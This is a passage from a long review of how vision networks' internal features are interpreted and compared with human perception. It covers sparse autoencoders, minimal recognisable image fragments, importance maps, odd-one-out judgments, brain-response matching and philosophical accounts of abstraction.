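A larger dictionary also produces more matches by chance, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size, with random weights. One test used an autoencoder trained on CLIP's activations for everyday scenes, with object names as the concepts. Groups of up to ten latents scored 0.34 above the untrained autoencoder when the dictionary had 256 latents and 0.40 above when it had 2,048. Choosing the ten latents that scored best individually gave only 0.08 and 0.16.

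Some of the matches were convincing. For cone-shaped bills, all four photographs with the highest activations had the attribute. For orange upperparts, most of the top photographs showed birds that were orange underneath. That group matched the colour but not its location on the bird, which is the kind of mistake that matters most when looking for parts. For purple underparts, none of the top four photographs was correct. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of purple underparts, which made the autoencoder less likely to learn a latent for them.

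The researchers also fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's activations for each attribute, much like fitting a concept activation vector. These classifiers did far better on the birds than the latents did. CLIP therefore contains information about the attributes that the autoencoders don't separate into latents, so the lack of a tail latent is also only weak evidence that a network has no tail feature.

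Labels like these can miss a latent that detects a part nearly every bird has. Nearly every bird has a bill, for example, so the collection describes only the kind of bill. A latent that responded to every bill would fire on almost every photograph and match none of the bill attributes well.

### Changing one attribute at a time

A latent can match "spotted breast" in the photographs because it responds to something else that spotted birds share, such as a forest background. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to change one attribute while leaving the bird, its pose and the background unchanged. They kept 2,933 of 3,063 image pairs, covering 43 attributes. They also removed objects from everyday scenes, which was harder, and kept 2,534 of 9,000 pairs.

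When a solid breast becomes spotted, the latents for "spotted" should switch on and those for "solid" should switch off. A change counts as +1 if a group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if nothing changes:

edit score = average change for the added attribute − average change for the removed attribute

In a made-up example with 100 pairs, the "spotted" group switches on in 40 and off in 5, for an average of 0.35. The "solid" group switches on in 10 and off in 30, for an average of −0.20. The edit score is the difference between these averages, 0.55 out of a possible 2.

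Trained autoencoders scored clearly higher than untrained ones, which scored close to zero. This comparison is a useful check on any measure of this kind, and several established measures failed it. One, which rates how similar a latent's top images are, barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained or random ones. Another, which compares how images group together before and after the autoencoder, gave the untrained version a higher score.

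Larger dictionaries helped the matching score more than the edit score. With TopK autoencoders trained on CLIP's activations for birds, the matching score improved up to 2,048 latents, but the edit score peaked early and then fell sharply. The extra latents fitted the labelled photographs but didn't respond properly when the attribute changed. The decline was milder with DINOv2, and one type of autoencoder kept improving with size. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionaries and, for TopK autoencoders, about 16 to 32 active latents.

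The edits are imperfect. In a blind check, annotators rejected 10.7% of the bird pairs that an automatic filter had passed. Latents for unedited attributes also switched on or off in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for everyday scenes. One case in five is a lot when the aim is to show that latents respond to a single property, though Klotz and colleagues call these rates low. Some of this switching may come from unintended changes in the pictures.

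### Measures that disagree

Most collections of photographs have no detailed labels, so researchers often judge an autoencoder by measures that don't need any. Chiaburu and colleagues compared several such measures across 27 combinations of three types of autoencoder, three networks and three collections of images. They also adapted a score from language research that tests whether a written explanation of a latent predicts where the latent fires.

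The score is the correlation between a latent's actual activations and those a language model predicts from a written explanation of the latent. Each image was divided into a 4 × 4 grid, and a model described every square. The language model received these descriptions for five images that strongly activated the latent, along with the activation in each square, and wrote the explanation. It then used the explanation to predict the activations for ten more images, half of them chosen at random.

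The autoencoders' reconstructions accounted for 89% to 99% of the variation in the original activations, but their average explanation scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that people can understand the latents.

The abstract's claim that the established measures correlate neither with one another nor with the explanation score is slightly too strong. Three pairs of established measures did correlate strongly, though two of them in the opposite direction from what the linear representation hypothesis suggests. For example, autoencoders with fewer active latents tended to have more strongly overlapping directions, whereas the hypothesis calls for both sparse activity and little overlap. With only three types of autoencoder, such a correlation may reflect their designs more than features in general. The explanation score didn't correlate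 strongly with any other measure, including the one based on how similar a latent's top images are.

Evidence for the explanation score is limited. Shuffling the descriptions lowered the score from 0.35 to about zero, so it does depend on what the images show. In a survey with 16 participants, it correlated with people's own scores at 0.62, but the survey covered only 14 images and two latents, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. The latents stood for branches and water, so the survey didn't test any animal parts. A latent for whiskers could also score low just because the descriptions didn't mention whiskers.

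### What makes a latent fire

In a vision transformer, a latent can be active in one part of a picture because of something in another part. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a CLIP latent they call "Despair", which in one photograph was most active on a patch of bare floor. They worked backwards from the activation to estimate how much each patch had contributed, and the most important patches showed spilled pills. A "roaring face" latent similarly depended on the eyes and nose as well as the open mouth.

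To test these estimates, they started with a blank image and added patches from the photograph one by one. The latent's activation recovered faster when they started with the patches their method ranked highest than with those where the latent was most active. They also inspected the first 100 latents in each layer. Latents that fired away from their apparent cause were rare in early layers but made up about 14% in layer 22. Activation maps alone don't show which latents these are.

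In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) sort latents by how much the surrounding picture affects where they fire. A latent labelled "dog" might respond to the whole animal or only to a bit of fur. They crop the same photograph twice, shifting the second crop by one patch, and compare where a latent fires in the area the crops share. The pixels there are identical, so any movement must come from the context. In three CLIP models, most latents stayed in place, while a smaller number moved a long way.

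Staying in place after a one-patch shift is limited evidence that a latent detects something local, because the shift leaves almost all of the surroundings in the picture. The latent could depend on a dog's whole body and still fire in the same spot.

Gu and colleagues change a latent and turn the result back into a picture. If latent k has activation z_k and direction w_k, they replace a patch's activations h with

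h′ = h + (γ − 1) z_k w_k

Setting γ to 0 removes the latent's contribution, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 doubles it. A separate decoder then converts the altered activations into an image. The photographs that activated one latent most strongly showed birds with pale tail feathers, but the latent might have represented the tail's pose or birds in flight. Increasing its contribution made the tail whiter, which suggests that it represents colour.

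They tested whether such altered pictures help to predict a latent's behaviour. A language model had to choose which of two similar photographs activated a latent more, so guessing would give 50%. On bird photographs with DINOv3, it was right 62.8% of the time with a written description of the latent and 66.3% with the images that activated it most. Adding ordinary photographs with low activations raised this to 73.0%, and adding the altered pictures raised it to 74.8%. The altered pictures helped in seven of eight comparisons, but never by more than 1.8 points, much less than ordinary photographs without the feature.

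The decoder also adds some uncertainty because it may fill in plausible details, as the image generators used to picture single units can. When Gu and colleagues altered a latent for individual patches, its activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. This rose to 87.0% for latents that describe the whole image, which they altered through many patch latents at once.

### Wings, antennae and tail feathers

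The clearest examples of latents for whole animal parts come from insects. Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, trained an autoencoder on DINOv2's activations for a large set of insect photographs. One latent was active on wings and another on antennae, across different groups of insects. Antennae are thin, like whiskers, so this is some evidence that a self-supervised network can represent whiskers when the photographs show them clearly.

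Pahuja and colleagues wanted to describe the traits that set a species apart. They selected latents that made up a larger share of the activity in one species than in its genus, drew a box around the area where each was active, and had a vision-language model describe it. For one spider, the model described a thin, elongated, light brown leg. Three experts rated samples of 30 descriptions on a five-point scale. Descriptions based on three images averaged 3.91 with the boxes and 3.15 without them, so the latents do seem to direct the model to relevant places.

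The ratings concern the descriptions, however, and the evidence for the wing and antenna latents is a set of example images. These can't show how often the latents miss a wing or fire on something else, or whether the wing itself causes the activity. The autoencoder also wasn't very sparse. About 690 latents were active at a time in the best-rated setting, compared with the 32 that Klotz and colleagues allowed in most of their autoencoders.

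For birds, the evidence mostly concerns properties of parts, such as the shape of a bill, the pattern on a breast or the whiteness of a tail. A latent for white tail feathers may not respond to dark tails, so it isn't a latent for tails in general. But turning it up brightened the tail instead of the whole bird, which suggests that DINOv3 or a similar network represents more than whiteness in general. Other examples from vision transformers include faces and the latent for many animals' foreheads described earlier. None of these is a cat's tail or whiskers, though the patterns that Fel and colleagues extracted from ResNet-50 included a whisker group.

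### Whether decisions depend on these latents

A latent for antennae shows that the information is present in the network, but a classifier may not use it. DINOv2 doesn't label animals until someone trains a classifier on its activations. The edited bird pictures test whether latents respond to an attribute, but not whether anything uses those latents to identify the species.

Pahuja and colleagues tested whether trait descriptions help a model name insects. Training a model called BioCLIP on these descriptions raised its accuracy on a separate set of photographs from 34.8% to 39.9%. But training it on the same collection with species labels raised accuracy to 39.6%, so the descriptions of legs and wings added almost nothing.

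Ro and colleagues removed latents from CLIP's activations and measured the effect on classification, segmentation and depth estimation. They conclude that latents with a stable location carry fine spatial detail and that the others carry information about the whole scene. But their smallest autoencoder has 24,576 latents, 32 for each of CLIP's 768 units, and they removed thousands together, which can't show what a single part contributes.

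The circuits described earlier come closer, because they connect individual latents to a class score, and the freight-car circuit includes wheels. A researcher could apply the removal test for the imagined tail unit to a group of tail latents by setting γ to zero for all of them at once in a trained classifier.

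## Comparing networks with people

Removing a group of tail latents could show that a classifier relies on them, but not that it recognises cats the way people do, because people may not rely on the features they name, as Hill pointed out. Calling a network human-like therefore also requires an experiment on people, preferably the same one used on the network. The shuffled and cue-conflict pictures made it possible to test both in the same way for shape and texture, but they reveal little about which parts of an object matter to people.

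### The smallest recognisable fragment

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of Recognition in Human and Computer Vision*, looked for the smallest pieces of a picture that people can recognise. They started with ten greyscale pictures of different objects. Whenever at least half of the viewers recognised a piece, the researchers made five slightly reduced versions of it, either cropped or at a lower resolution, and showed them to other people. If none of the five reached 50% recognition, they called the piece a *minimal recognisable configuration*, or minimal fragment. About 14,000 people viewed 3,553 pieces online, and nobody saw two pieces of the same picture.

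A small cut to an image fragment usually made it much harder for people to recognise. According to *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, recognition fell by an average of 0.71, equivalent to 85% of viewers recognising a fragment and 14% recognising its reduced version. The average drop was 0.14 for the computer models that Ullman and colleagues tested, which included a deep convolutional network. They concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models lacked.

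People can also name what is inside a minimal fragment. *Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images* (2017) compares such fragments with their unrecognisable versions to find which component, or which relation between components, the unrecognisable versions lack. It concludes that the smallest fragments people can recognise are also the smallest they can interpret. This is better evidence that parts matter to human vision than the attribute lists are, because these people had to recognise something rather than describe a category. It doesn't show that people find the parts first, because someone who has realised that a blurry patch is a horse's head can then work out which smudge must be the ear. Ullman and colleagues suspect that recognition works partly in this order.

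However, the comparison with machines has a flaw. The researchers searched thousands of image pieces for the places where people's recognition collapses, then checked whether the models' recognition collapsed in the same places. A model whose recognition collapsed just as sharply elsewhere would have seemed to decline gradually.

In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) tested every square region of a given size in 500 ImageNet photographs. They recorded where shifting the region by one pixel or shrinking it by two pixels changed a network's answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Such regions were common for VGG-16, Inception and ResNet. Among regions a fifth as wide as the picture, about one in 250 made ResNet fail whichever way the researchers shrank it.

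These changes affected people much less than the networks. When Srivastava and colleagues showed 40 pairs of regions to separate groups of 20 people, recognition differed by 14.5 percentage points on average, while the networks' confidence differed by 56. On six of the pictures from the 2016 study, a small sample, the networks' fragile regions overlapped with people's minimal fragments by less than 6%. People's fragments centred on parts such as an eagle's head or wing, but the networks' regions often contained mostly background.

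*Five points to check* then repeated the original procedure with a network, BagNet, in place of people. The program cropped or blurred a picture step by step, always keeping the version BagNet recognised best, until BagNet's probability for the correct class fell below 0.5 for every reduced version. The average drop at that point was 0.99, compared with 0.71 for people.

BagNet only adds up evidence from separate patches, whatever their arrangement, yet it collapses more abruptly than people do, which undermines the idea that a sudden collapse is a sign of human-like vision. Part of the contrast comes from the units, since the human figure is a share of viewers and BagNet's is a probability that softmax tends to push towards 0 or 1. Where the collapses happen is more informative than how sudden they are. If people can recognise a fragment of a cat's muzzle until somebody trims off the whiskers,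 the whiskers mattered in that fragment. To show the same for a network, a researcher would have to find the network's own minimal fragments and check whether any depend on whiskers.

### Newer fragments, and what the viewer already knows

Later video studies mostly kept the older design, which bases the test on people's failures. In *What can human minimal videos tell us about dynamic recognition models?* (2021), people's recognition of rowing fell by 0.63 when the researchers reduced the visible area and by 0.68 when they reduced the motion information. The scores of a network that recognised ordinary clips well changed significantly less.

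Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*, used 36 kitchen videos filmed from the cook's point of view. People typed what they thought the action was, and the researchers kept cropping the videos until fewer than half got it right. They also tested a video model built on a CLIP vision transformer. At the last crop, people's accuracy fell by 31 to 43 percentage points, depending on the action, while the change in the model's confidence ranged from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 2.

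These figures have the same bias as the 2016 comparison, and a second problem. To compare the model with people fairly, Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues counted only fragments on which the model's confidence exceeded a threshold, which they set so that as many fragments passed as people recognised. For *put*, people recognised 59% of the fragments, and the threshold was only 0.15. The model was therefore unsure about many fragments before the final crop, so its confidence could not fall much further.

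Their analysis of what the crops contained is more useful. People depended mainly on the hand and the object it was handling, while the model relied more on other objects in the kitchen. A person recognises *cut* from a hand and a knife, while the model may recognise it from a chopping board and a worktop. Since both answers are correct, a high score on whole videos would not reveal the difference.

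What people can see in a fragment also depends on what they already know. Casile, Cordier and colleagues, in *Neural correlates of minimal recognizable configurations in the human brain*, showed Ullman's pictures to 12 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients first saw fragments too small to recognise, then the minimal fragments, then the whole objects, and finally the first fragments again. Recognition of the smallest fragments was initially 87% lower than recognition of the minimal ones, but it rose by 78% after the patients had seen the whole objects. Each block contained only two kinds of object, which would have made guessing easier by the end, but probably not by enough to explain such a large rise.

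The pixels in the smallest fragments hadn't changed, so they must have contained usable information all along. Failing to recognise a fragment therefore doesn't show that a person or network can't detect what is in it. The recordings also suggested that, when patients recognised a minimal fragment, signals ran first from the frontal lobe to the temporal lobe, then in the opposite direction. Casile and colleagues take this as evidence against models that, like CaffeNet, only pass information forwards. A network could use all the features people use and still combine them by a different process.

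### Maps of the regions that matter

An *importance map* covers the whole picture instead of testing one fragment at a time. To make one for people, researchers ask them to mark the regions that identify the object, for instance by brushing over a photograph so that a partner can guess what it shows. For a network, a common method calculates how much the class score s would change if each pixel xᵢ changed slightly:

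importance of pixel i = |∂s/∂xᵢ|

This is the kind of slope used to generate pictures that excite a unit, but here the photograph is not changed. The researchers then blur the two maps slightly and compare how they rank the regions. The following example uses invented ranks for a photograph of a cat on a sofa.

| Region | People's rank | Network's rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 1 | 2 | 1 |
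| Ears | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Muzzle and whiskers | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tail | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Back | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Sofa | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4. For six regions, the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 4 / (6 × 35), or 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The network scores this high even though it ranks the cat's back above its tail. It also matches people exactly on the muzzle, but the map shows only where the evidence is, not whether the network is sensitive to the whiskers, the nose or the fur between them.

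The slope can also be misleading about which parts of the image matter. If a network's score for "cat" is already near its maximum, changing the ears slightly may hardly affect it, even though removing them would lower it. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, judge that neither such maps nor pictures of what activates a unit sufficiently explain what networks have learned.

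Thomas Fel and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the Object Recognition Strategies of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, compared maps from people with those of 84 networks trained on ImageNet. They found a trade-off, in which the more accurate networks tended to agree less with people about where to look. They then trained networks to agree, using an error of roughly this form:

total error = label error + λ × difference between the network's map and people's map

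The program compares the maps at several resolutions, so a network isn't penalised much for being a few pixels off. Networks trained this way agreed better with people and classified more accurately, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. But once the maps are used in training, agreement with them is no longer independent evidence of how the network works. The penalty encourages sensitivity in the region of the muzzle, which a network could achieve with a detector for short pale fur.

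Drew Linsley, Pinyuan Feng and Thomas Serre (2025) extended the argument in *Better Artificial Intelligence Does Not Mean Better Models of Biology*. As earlier networks improved at recognising objects, they also matched primate behaviour and brain responses more closely. On the three benchmarks examined in the paper, this match has levelled off or begun to fall as networks reach or pass human accuracy. Linsley and colleagues suggest that the networks have learned visual strategies that primates don't use, and that vision science should develop its own models instead of waiting for better ones from industry.

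Accuracy can also rise without a network improving much on photographs that people find hard. MIT News' *Image recognition accuracy* describes an experiment in which people saw photographs for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds and chose the object from 50 options. Existing test sets consisted mostly of photographs that people recognise from a brief glimpse. Larger models improved considerably on those and less on photographs that people need longer to recognise, although CLIP models moved towards a more human pattern.

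These results seem to conflict with the anagram and shuffling tests, where some of the newest networks came closest to people, but the tests measure different things. An anagram tests whether a network can use the arrangement of the pieces when no other evidence gives the answer. An importance map shows which regions affect the network's score in an ordinary photograph, where fur, background and arrangement all point to the same answer. A network that has learned more kinds of evidence than people use could therefore do well on anagrams and badly on importance maps.

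### Which is the odd one out?

People also reveal how they represent things by judging which are alike. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that is least like the other two. With enough of these *triplets*, researchers can work out which properties people base their choices on.

To give a network the same odd-one-out task, researchers record its list of activations for each picture, called an embedding. *Are These the Same Apple?* (2023) uses four pictures of similar objects and takes the network's answer to be the picture whose embedding is farthest from the others. This version has a right answer because one of the objects really is different. Triplets of unrelated things usually have no right answer, so researchers can only test whether the network makes the same choices as people.

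Suppose the pictures show a ginger cat, a grey elephant and an orange cushion, and only two properties count, being an animal and being orange. For a person, the cat might have the values (2, 1), the elephant (2, 0) and the cushion (0, 1). Multiplying matching values and adding the products gives each pair a similarity:

cat and elephant: 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4

cat and cushion: 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1

elephant and cushion: 2 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0

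A common model of the choice applies softmax to the three similarities. This gives a 94% probability that the cat and the elephant are the closest pair and the cushion is the odd one out. A network that gives more weight to colour might have the values (1, 2) for the cat, (1, 0) for the elephant and (0, 2) for the cushion. The cat then has a similarity of 4 with the cushion and only 1 with the elephant, so the elephant is the odd one out with a probability of 94%.

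Florian Mahner and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of analysis in reverse in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*. They started with a very large number of triplet choices made by people and by a network, then calculated one small set of properties that would reproduce the people's choices and another that would reproduce the network's. People's properties were mostly about meaning, such as whether something is an animal or a tool. The network's set included some of those, but visual properties such as colour, shape and texture clearly dominated. Many of the network's properties looked easy to interpret from example pictures, but a closer comparison with people's properties found substantial differences.

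The main network in that analysis was VGG-16, which learned from class labels alone, so the balance may differ in models also trained on text. The method is still more informative than a single similarity score because it shows how the two systems differ.

Triplet choices reveal less about parts. In the example, "has a tail" could replace "is an animal" without changing any of the numbers, because the cat and the elephant have tails and the cushion doesn't. Separating the two properties would require triplets such as a cat, a frog and a kite with a long tail. Somebody who groups the cat with the frog is using *animal*, while somebody who groups it with the kite may be using the tail. In most sets of everyday pictures, these properties occur together too often for the choices to reveal which one people or networks use.

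In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2025), Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues used human choices to retrain networks. People sort things at several levels at once. They group a cat with a lizard rather than a lorry, a tabby with another tabby rather than a lynx, and can still say which of three tabbies looks least like the others. The researchers argue that existing networks don't capture all of these levels accurately.

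The researchers first adjusted one model, the teacher, until it predicted people's odd-one-out choices well. They used the teacher to generate judgments for a much larger collection of pictures than people could have judged, then trained several existing vision models to reproduce those judgments. They also collected new human judgments covering coarse distinctions, fine distinctions and the boundaries between classes. The retrained models matched people's choices and uncertainty more closely, and did better at a range of other tasks, including recognising things in pictures unlike those they had trained on.

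The improvement on other tasks suggests that the models learned to do more than imitate answers. But the training conveys only judgments of similarity, and a network can learn to group two tabbies by their coats, their faces or their tails. Whether grouping things as people do counts as abstraction depends on how the word is defined.

### Predicting the brain

In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared vision networks directly with brain activity, using scans of eight people who had each looked at thousands of photographs. A scan divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and records a response from each. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of six vision models, then matched each voxel with the latent whose activity across the photographs was most similar.

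The highest similarity was 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match. That figure comes from all the models combined, and it is hard to reconcile with the individual models' results, none of which exceeds 0.64. The average over voxels was 0.24. Because the researchers had standardised both sets of responses, this means that a typical voxel's best latent accounts for about 6% of the variation in its response.

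Searching so many latents for the best match also raises the scores. With 12,288 latents in each of 12 layers, there are about 147,000 candidates. If the latents and the voxel were pure noise, the best match over 9,000 photographs would still have a similarity of about 0.05. The average of 0.24 is well above that, so the models and the brain share something. For example, latents that matched the brain's face area responded to faces, and there were similar matches for bodies, scenes, words and food.

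A network and a brain can both respond to pictures of faces while relying on different features of those faces. This is the central complaint of Bowers and colleagues in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*. Most tests that compare networks with the brain use photographs in which many features occur together, and a network scores well if it predicts the brain's responses, whichever features it uses.

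A latent can predict brain activity well even when it responds to a different feature. Suppose a patch of cortex responds only to whiskers and a latent responds only to cat fur. If whiskers and fur have a correlation of 0.8 across the photographs, the latent accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in the cortical response, which would be an excellent result for a brain comparison. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to vary one feature at a time instead, as psychologists do. They argue that networks often fail such experiments even when they predict brain activity well.

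Comparing errors on individual pictures is stricter than comparing accuracy, but it has the same limitation. Suppose a person and a network each label 80 of 100 photographs correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, so they would agree on 68% by chance. If they are actually both wrong on 10, they are both right on 70 and agree on 80%. *Error consistency* measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieve:

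(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A high value means the person and the network find the same photographs difficult. If those photographs are blurred, the blur may have hidden the whiskers from the person and the fur texture from the network.

Bowers and colleagues published their article with replies from other researchers. Tal Golan and colleagues answered that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses about vision, not a single hypothesis, so the failure of some networks is not evidence against all of them. James DiCarlo and colleagues defended shared benchmarks, arguing that a scientific account of vision needs both models that can take any image as input and a common way to score them.

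Both replies are reasonable, but neither justifies inferring shared features from good prediction. If networks are a language for hypotheses, each network still has to pass the experiment that would distinguish whiskers from fur. A shared benchmark can include that experiment, but its result needs a separate score because averaging it with dozens of others would hide it.

Wichmann and Geirhos call networks "promising—but not yet adequate" as models of how people recognise objects. They don't object to the networks' complexity, because they doubt that a simple model could ever predict something as complicated as human vision. They distinguish statistical models, which only have to produce the right response to an image, from mechanistic models, which also have to produce it through causes like those in the person. They consider current networks statistical models at best, and warn against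 treating a tool as a theory just because it works. A network could therefore predict very well which photographs people will label *cat* and still be a poor guide to whether people look at the whiskers.

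## What the evidence says about abstraction

Abstraction means treating different things as the same in some respect, so a network could label cats by features that people never use and still be abstracting. The word covers at least three abilities, and each needs different evidence.

*Tolerance* means ignoring variation that doesn't matter. A network with tolerance for cats responds similarly to a cat whether it is facing the camera, walking away or asleep, but differently to a dog in the same poses. Researchers can test for this by checking whether two views of a cat produce more similar activations than a cat and a dog seen from the same angle.

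*Structure* is how an object's parts are arranged, such as two ears above two eyes, with whiskers on either side of a nose. A network that represents structure should respond less when the parts are rearranged, but still respond when other things take their places, as in a cat's face made of fruit.

*Rule use* is applying something learned from a few cases to cases of an unfamiliar kind. Someone who has learned from pictures of cats to pick the one with the longest tail can do the same with lizards, or even kites. A test of rule use needs new material that shares little with the examples except the rule.

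A system can have one of these abilities without the others. BagNet, which adds up evidence from separate patches, gives an ear the same weight wherever it appears. This makes it extremely tolerant of changes in position but unable to represent structure.

### How a network could ignore position and pose

The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), argues that convolutional networks achieve tolerance through what he calls *transformational abstraction*. He thinks this solves an old problem for empiricists, who hold that knowledge comes from experience. John Locke believed that people form the general idea of a triangle from the particular triangles they see. But those triangles have incompatible properties, since some have a right angle and others don't. Locke wrote that the general idea must be "all and none of these at once", and George Berkeley ridiculed him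 for it. Berkeley and David Hume proposed instead that people reason with particular triangles that stand for the whole class. They still had to explain how the mind picks suitable examples, which Hume attributed to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

Buckner's answer to Locke's problem relies on filtering, rectification and pooling, the operations described earlier for CaffeNet. Suppose a filter detects the slanted edge of an ear, and its values at three neighbouring positions are −2, 6 and 1. Rectification changes the −2 to 0, so a mismatch in one place can't cancel a match in another when later layers add up the evidence. Pooling keeps the largest value, 6. If the cat is slightly further to the right in a second photograph, the three values might be −1, −2 and 6. Pooling again gives 6, so the next layer receives the same number for both photographs. That layer also filters and pools,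 which makes the network tolerant of larger shifts.

Changes of pose require more than pooling. Buckner describes pooling as combining lines of different sizes and orientations as well as positions, but CaffeNet pools each map separately, so its pooling removes only differences in position. To treat an upright ear and a tilted ear alike, a later unit has to take positive input from the detectors for both. The dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 shows that training can produce such a unit, because the circuit's last unit takes input from both the left-facing and right-facing pathways.

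Later layers change which pictures the network treats as similar. Suppose two numbers describe each photograph, one for the species and one for the viewing angle. A cat from the front is at (1, 5), a cat from behind at (1, −5) and a dog from the front at (2, 5). The two cats are 10 apart, while the front-facing cat and dog are only 1 apart. If later layers multiply the first number by 4 and the second by 0.05, the two cats end up 0.5 apart and the front-facing cat and dog 4 apart.

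Raw pixels don't separate species from viewing angle so neatly, so a real network has to bend the space as well as stretch it. Buckner borrows a comparison from neuroscience, in which the categories are like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. Each layer of the network unfolds them a little, until a flat boundary can separate them. On this account, the general idea of a triangle is the region of the transformed space where all the triangles end up, rather than a mental picture with contradictory angles.

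To address Hume's problem, Buckner proposes running the transformations backwards, from a point in the *cat* region to a picture of a particular cat. He cites a study that found properties such as position and size easiest to read from a network's deepest layers, even though pooling discards exact positions and so seems to rule out this reversal. The network may separate these properties from the object's identity instead of deleting them. Reversing a classifier still needs extra training or assumptions to fill in what pooling has lost, but by 2015 generative networks could draw plausible new chairs from many angles. Chairs were a notable example because the roboticist Rodney Brooks had complained in 1991 that no vision program could find arbitrary chairs in arbitrary images.

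### Tolerance of the wrong changes

Buckner defines abstraction as a matter of degree, relative to a set of tasks. One representation is more abstract than another if it tolerates more of the variation that a system has to overcome to succeed at those tasks. This makes abstraction measurable, but it also means the training task determines which variation counts. Cats in ordinary training photographs have cat fur, so a network trained on them doesn't need to tolerate a change of skin. By this definition, ResNet-50 can call the cat with elephant skin an elephant and still have an abstract representation of cats.

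VGG-19's results on silhouettes fit less well with human-like abstraction. In that small test, VGG-19 mostly still recognized objects after their pieces were rearranged, which ruins the shape for people, but failed when the edges were saw-toothed, which people mostly overlook.

The anagram pictures come close to the comparison Buckner uses to explain tolerance. In his example, two cats should count as more alike than a cat and a dog, even if one of the cats has its back to the viewer while the other cat and the dog both face forwards. EVA-CLIP's last layers grouped the pictures by animal, while ResNet-50 grouped them by their shared pieces at every layer.

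This supports the general idea of transformational abstraction better than it supports the proposed mechanism. ResNet-50 has convolutional filters and pooling, but EVA-CLIP is a vision transformer and doesn't pool neighbouring activations layer by layer. Buckner allows that operations other than max-pooling could combine different versions of a feature, and the weighted sums in a transformer might do this. The transformer result arguably helps the empiricist side, because a vision transformer has to learn more from experience. Convolution and pooling build in the assumption that an object's exact position doesn't affect what it is, which Buckner accepts because it applies to objects in general and not to cats in particular.

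Tolerance also has limits that more layers may not remove. Buckner leaves open whether a convolutional network could discover an abstract property such as number. The number of cats in a picture stays the same however they are rearranged, and it isn't clear how a network could learn to check every possible rearrangement by filtering and pooling. He suggests that a network might need extra components to state and test hypotheses about such properties.

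### Artefacts and discoveries

In 2018, Buckner treated adversarial examples mainly as a limit on how closely networks model human vision. After Ilyas and colleagues showed that features people can't see may predict labels in new photographs, he considered what such features could be. Boge's *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2024) quotes a 2020 article in which Buckner divided them into artefacts and "inherent data patterns detectable only by non-human processing".

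An artefact is a pattern produced by the way a device or program handles data. For example, some generated pictures contain a faint checkerboard, regardless of what they show, because the network builds them from overlapping windows. Suppose most cat photographs in a collection come from phones that sharpen fine detail in a characteristic way. The sharpening would help to predict *cat* on new photographs from the same phones, even though it is a product of the phones. Finding a regularity in how cats' fur grows that is too fine for people to notice would instead be a discovery about cats.

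A network's accuracy on new photographs from the same source can't show whether it relies on a pattern in the cats' fur or on the camera's sharpening. Photographing the same cats with different cameras could, because the sharpening would change and the fur pattern should remain, provided the cameras can resolve it. Li and colleagues found that non-robust features transfer poorly to other kinds of training, which is some reason to suspect that the features are artefacts, but not conclusive evidence.

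### Proxies for concepts

Boge accepts that networks develop something that works like a concept, but he doubts that it is one. His standard for concepts comes partly from work on animals. The parrot Alex could answer questions about whether objects were the same or different in colour or shape, including objects he had never seen. The philosophers Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels explain this by crediting Alex with a small web of concepts. To have the concept *red*, an animal also needs concepts of at least one contrasting colour and two contrasting shapes. It can combine red with either shape, but not with the other colour.

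Boge defines a *functional concept proxy* as something that does everything a concept would do in one set of tasks but fails to do so in some task outside that set. One network learned to play a pinball video game better than people without using the flippers. It nudged the table so that the ball passed over a high-scoring switch again and again. A real machine would probably tilt and end the turn, so whatever the network had learned about pinball worked only in the software.

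A proxy can be impressive within its own tasks. Researchers trained a network called SciNet to predict a pendulum's position from its earlier positions, and forced the information through three units in the middle. One unit came to track how quickly the swing dies away, and another tracked the strength of the restoring force. Physicists use the same two constants, but nobody had given them to the network. The third unit was barely active. Boge thinks SciNet has useful proxies for these concepts but probably lacks their links to the rest of physics.

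Boge's main evidence that such links are missing comes from the image generators that Bau and colleagues studied. Switching off the tree units removed trees, as it should. But other units produced patterns of vertical bars or greyish-violet smudges in pictures of bedrooms, and switching those off improved the pictures. A person who knows what a bed is wouldn't associate it with violet smudges. Boge concludes that the generator had learned correlations between patterns of pixels, and that saying it had a concept of a smudge would stretch the word "concept" too far.

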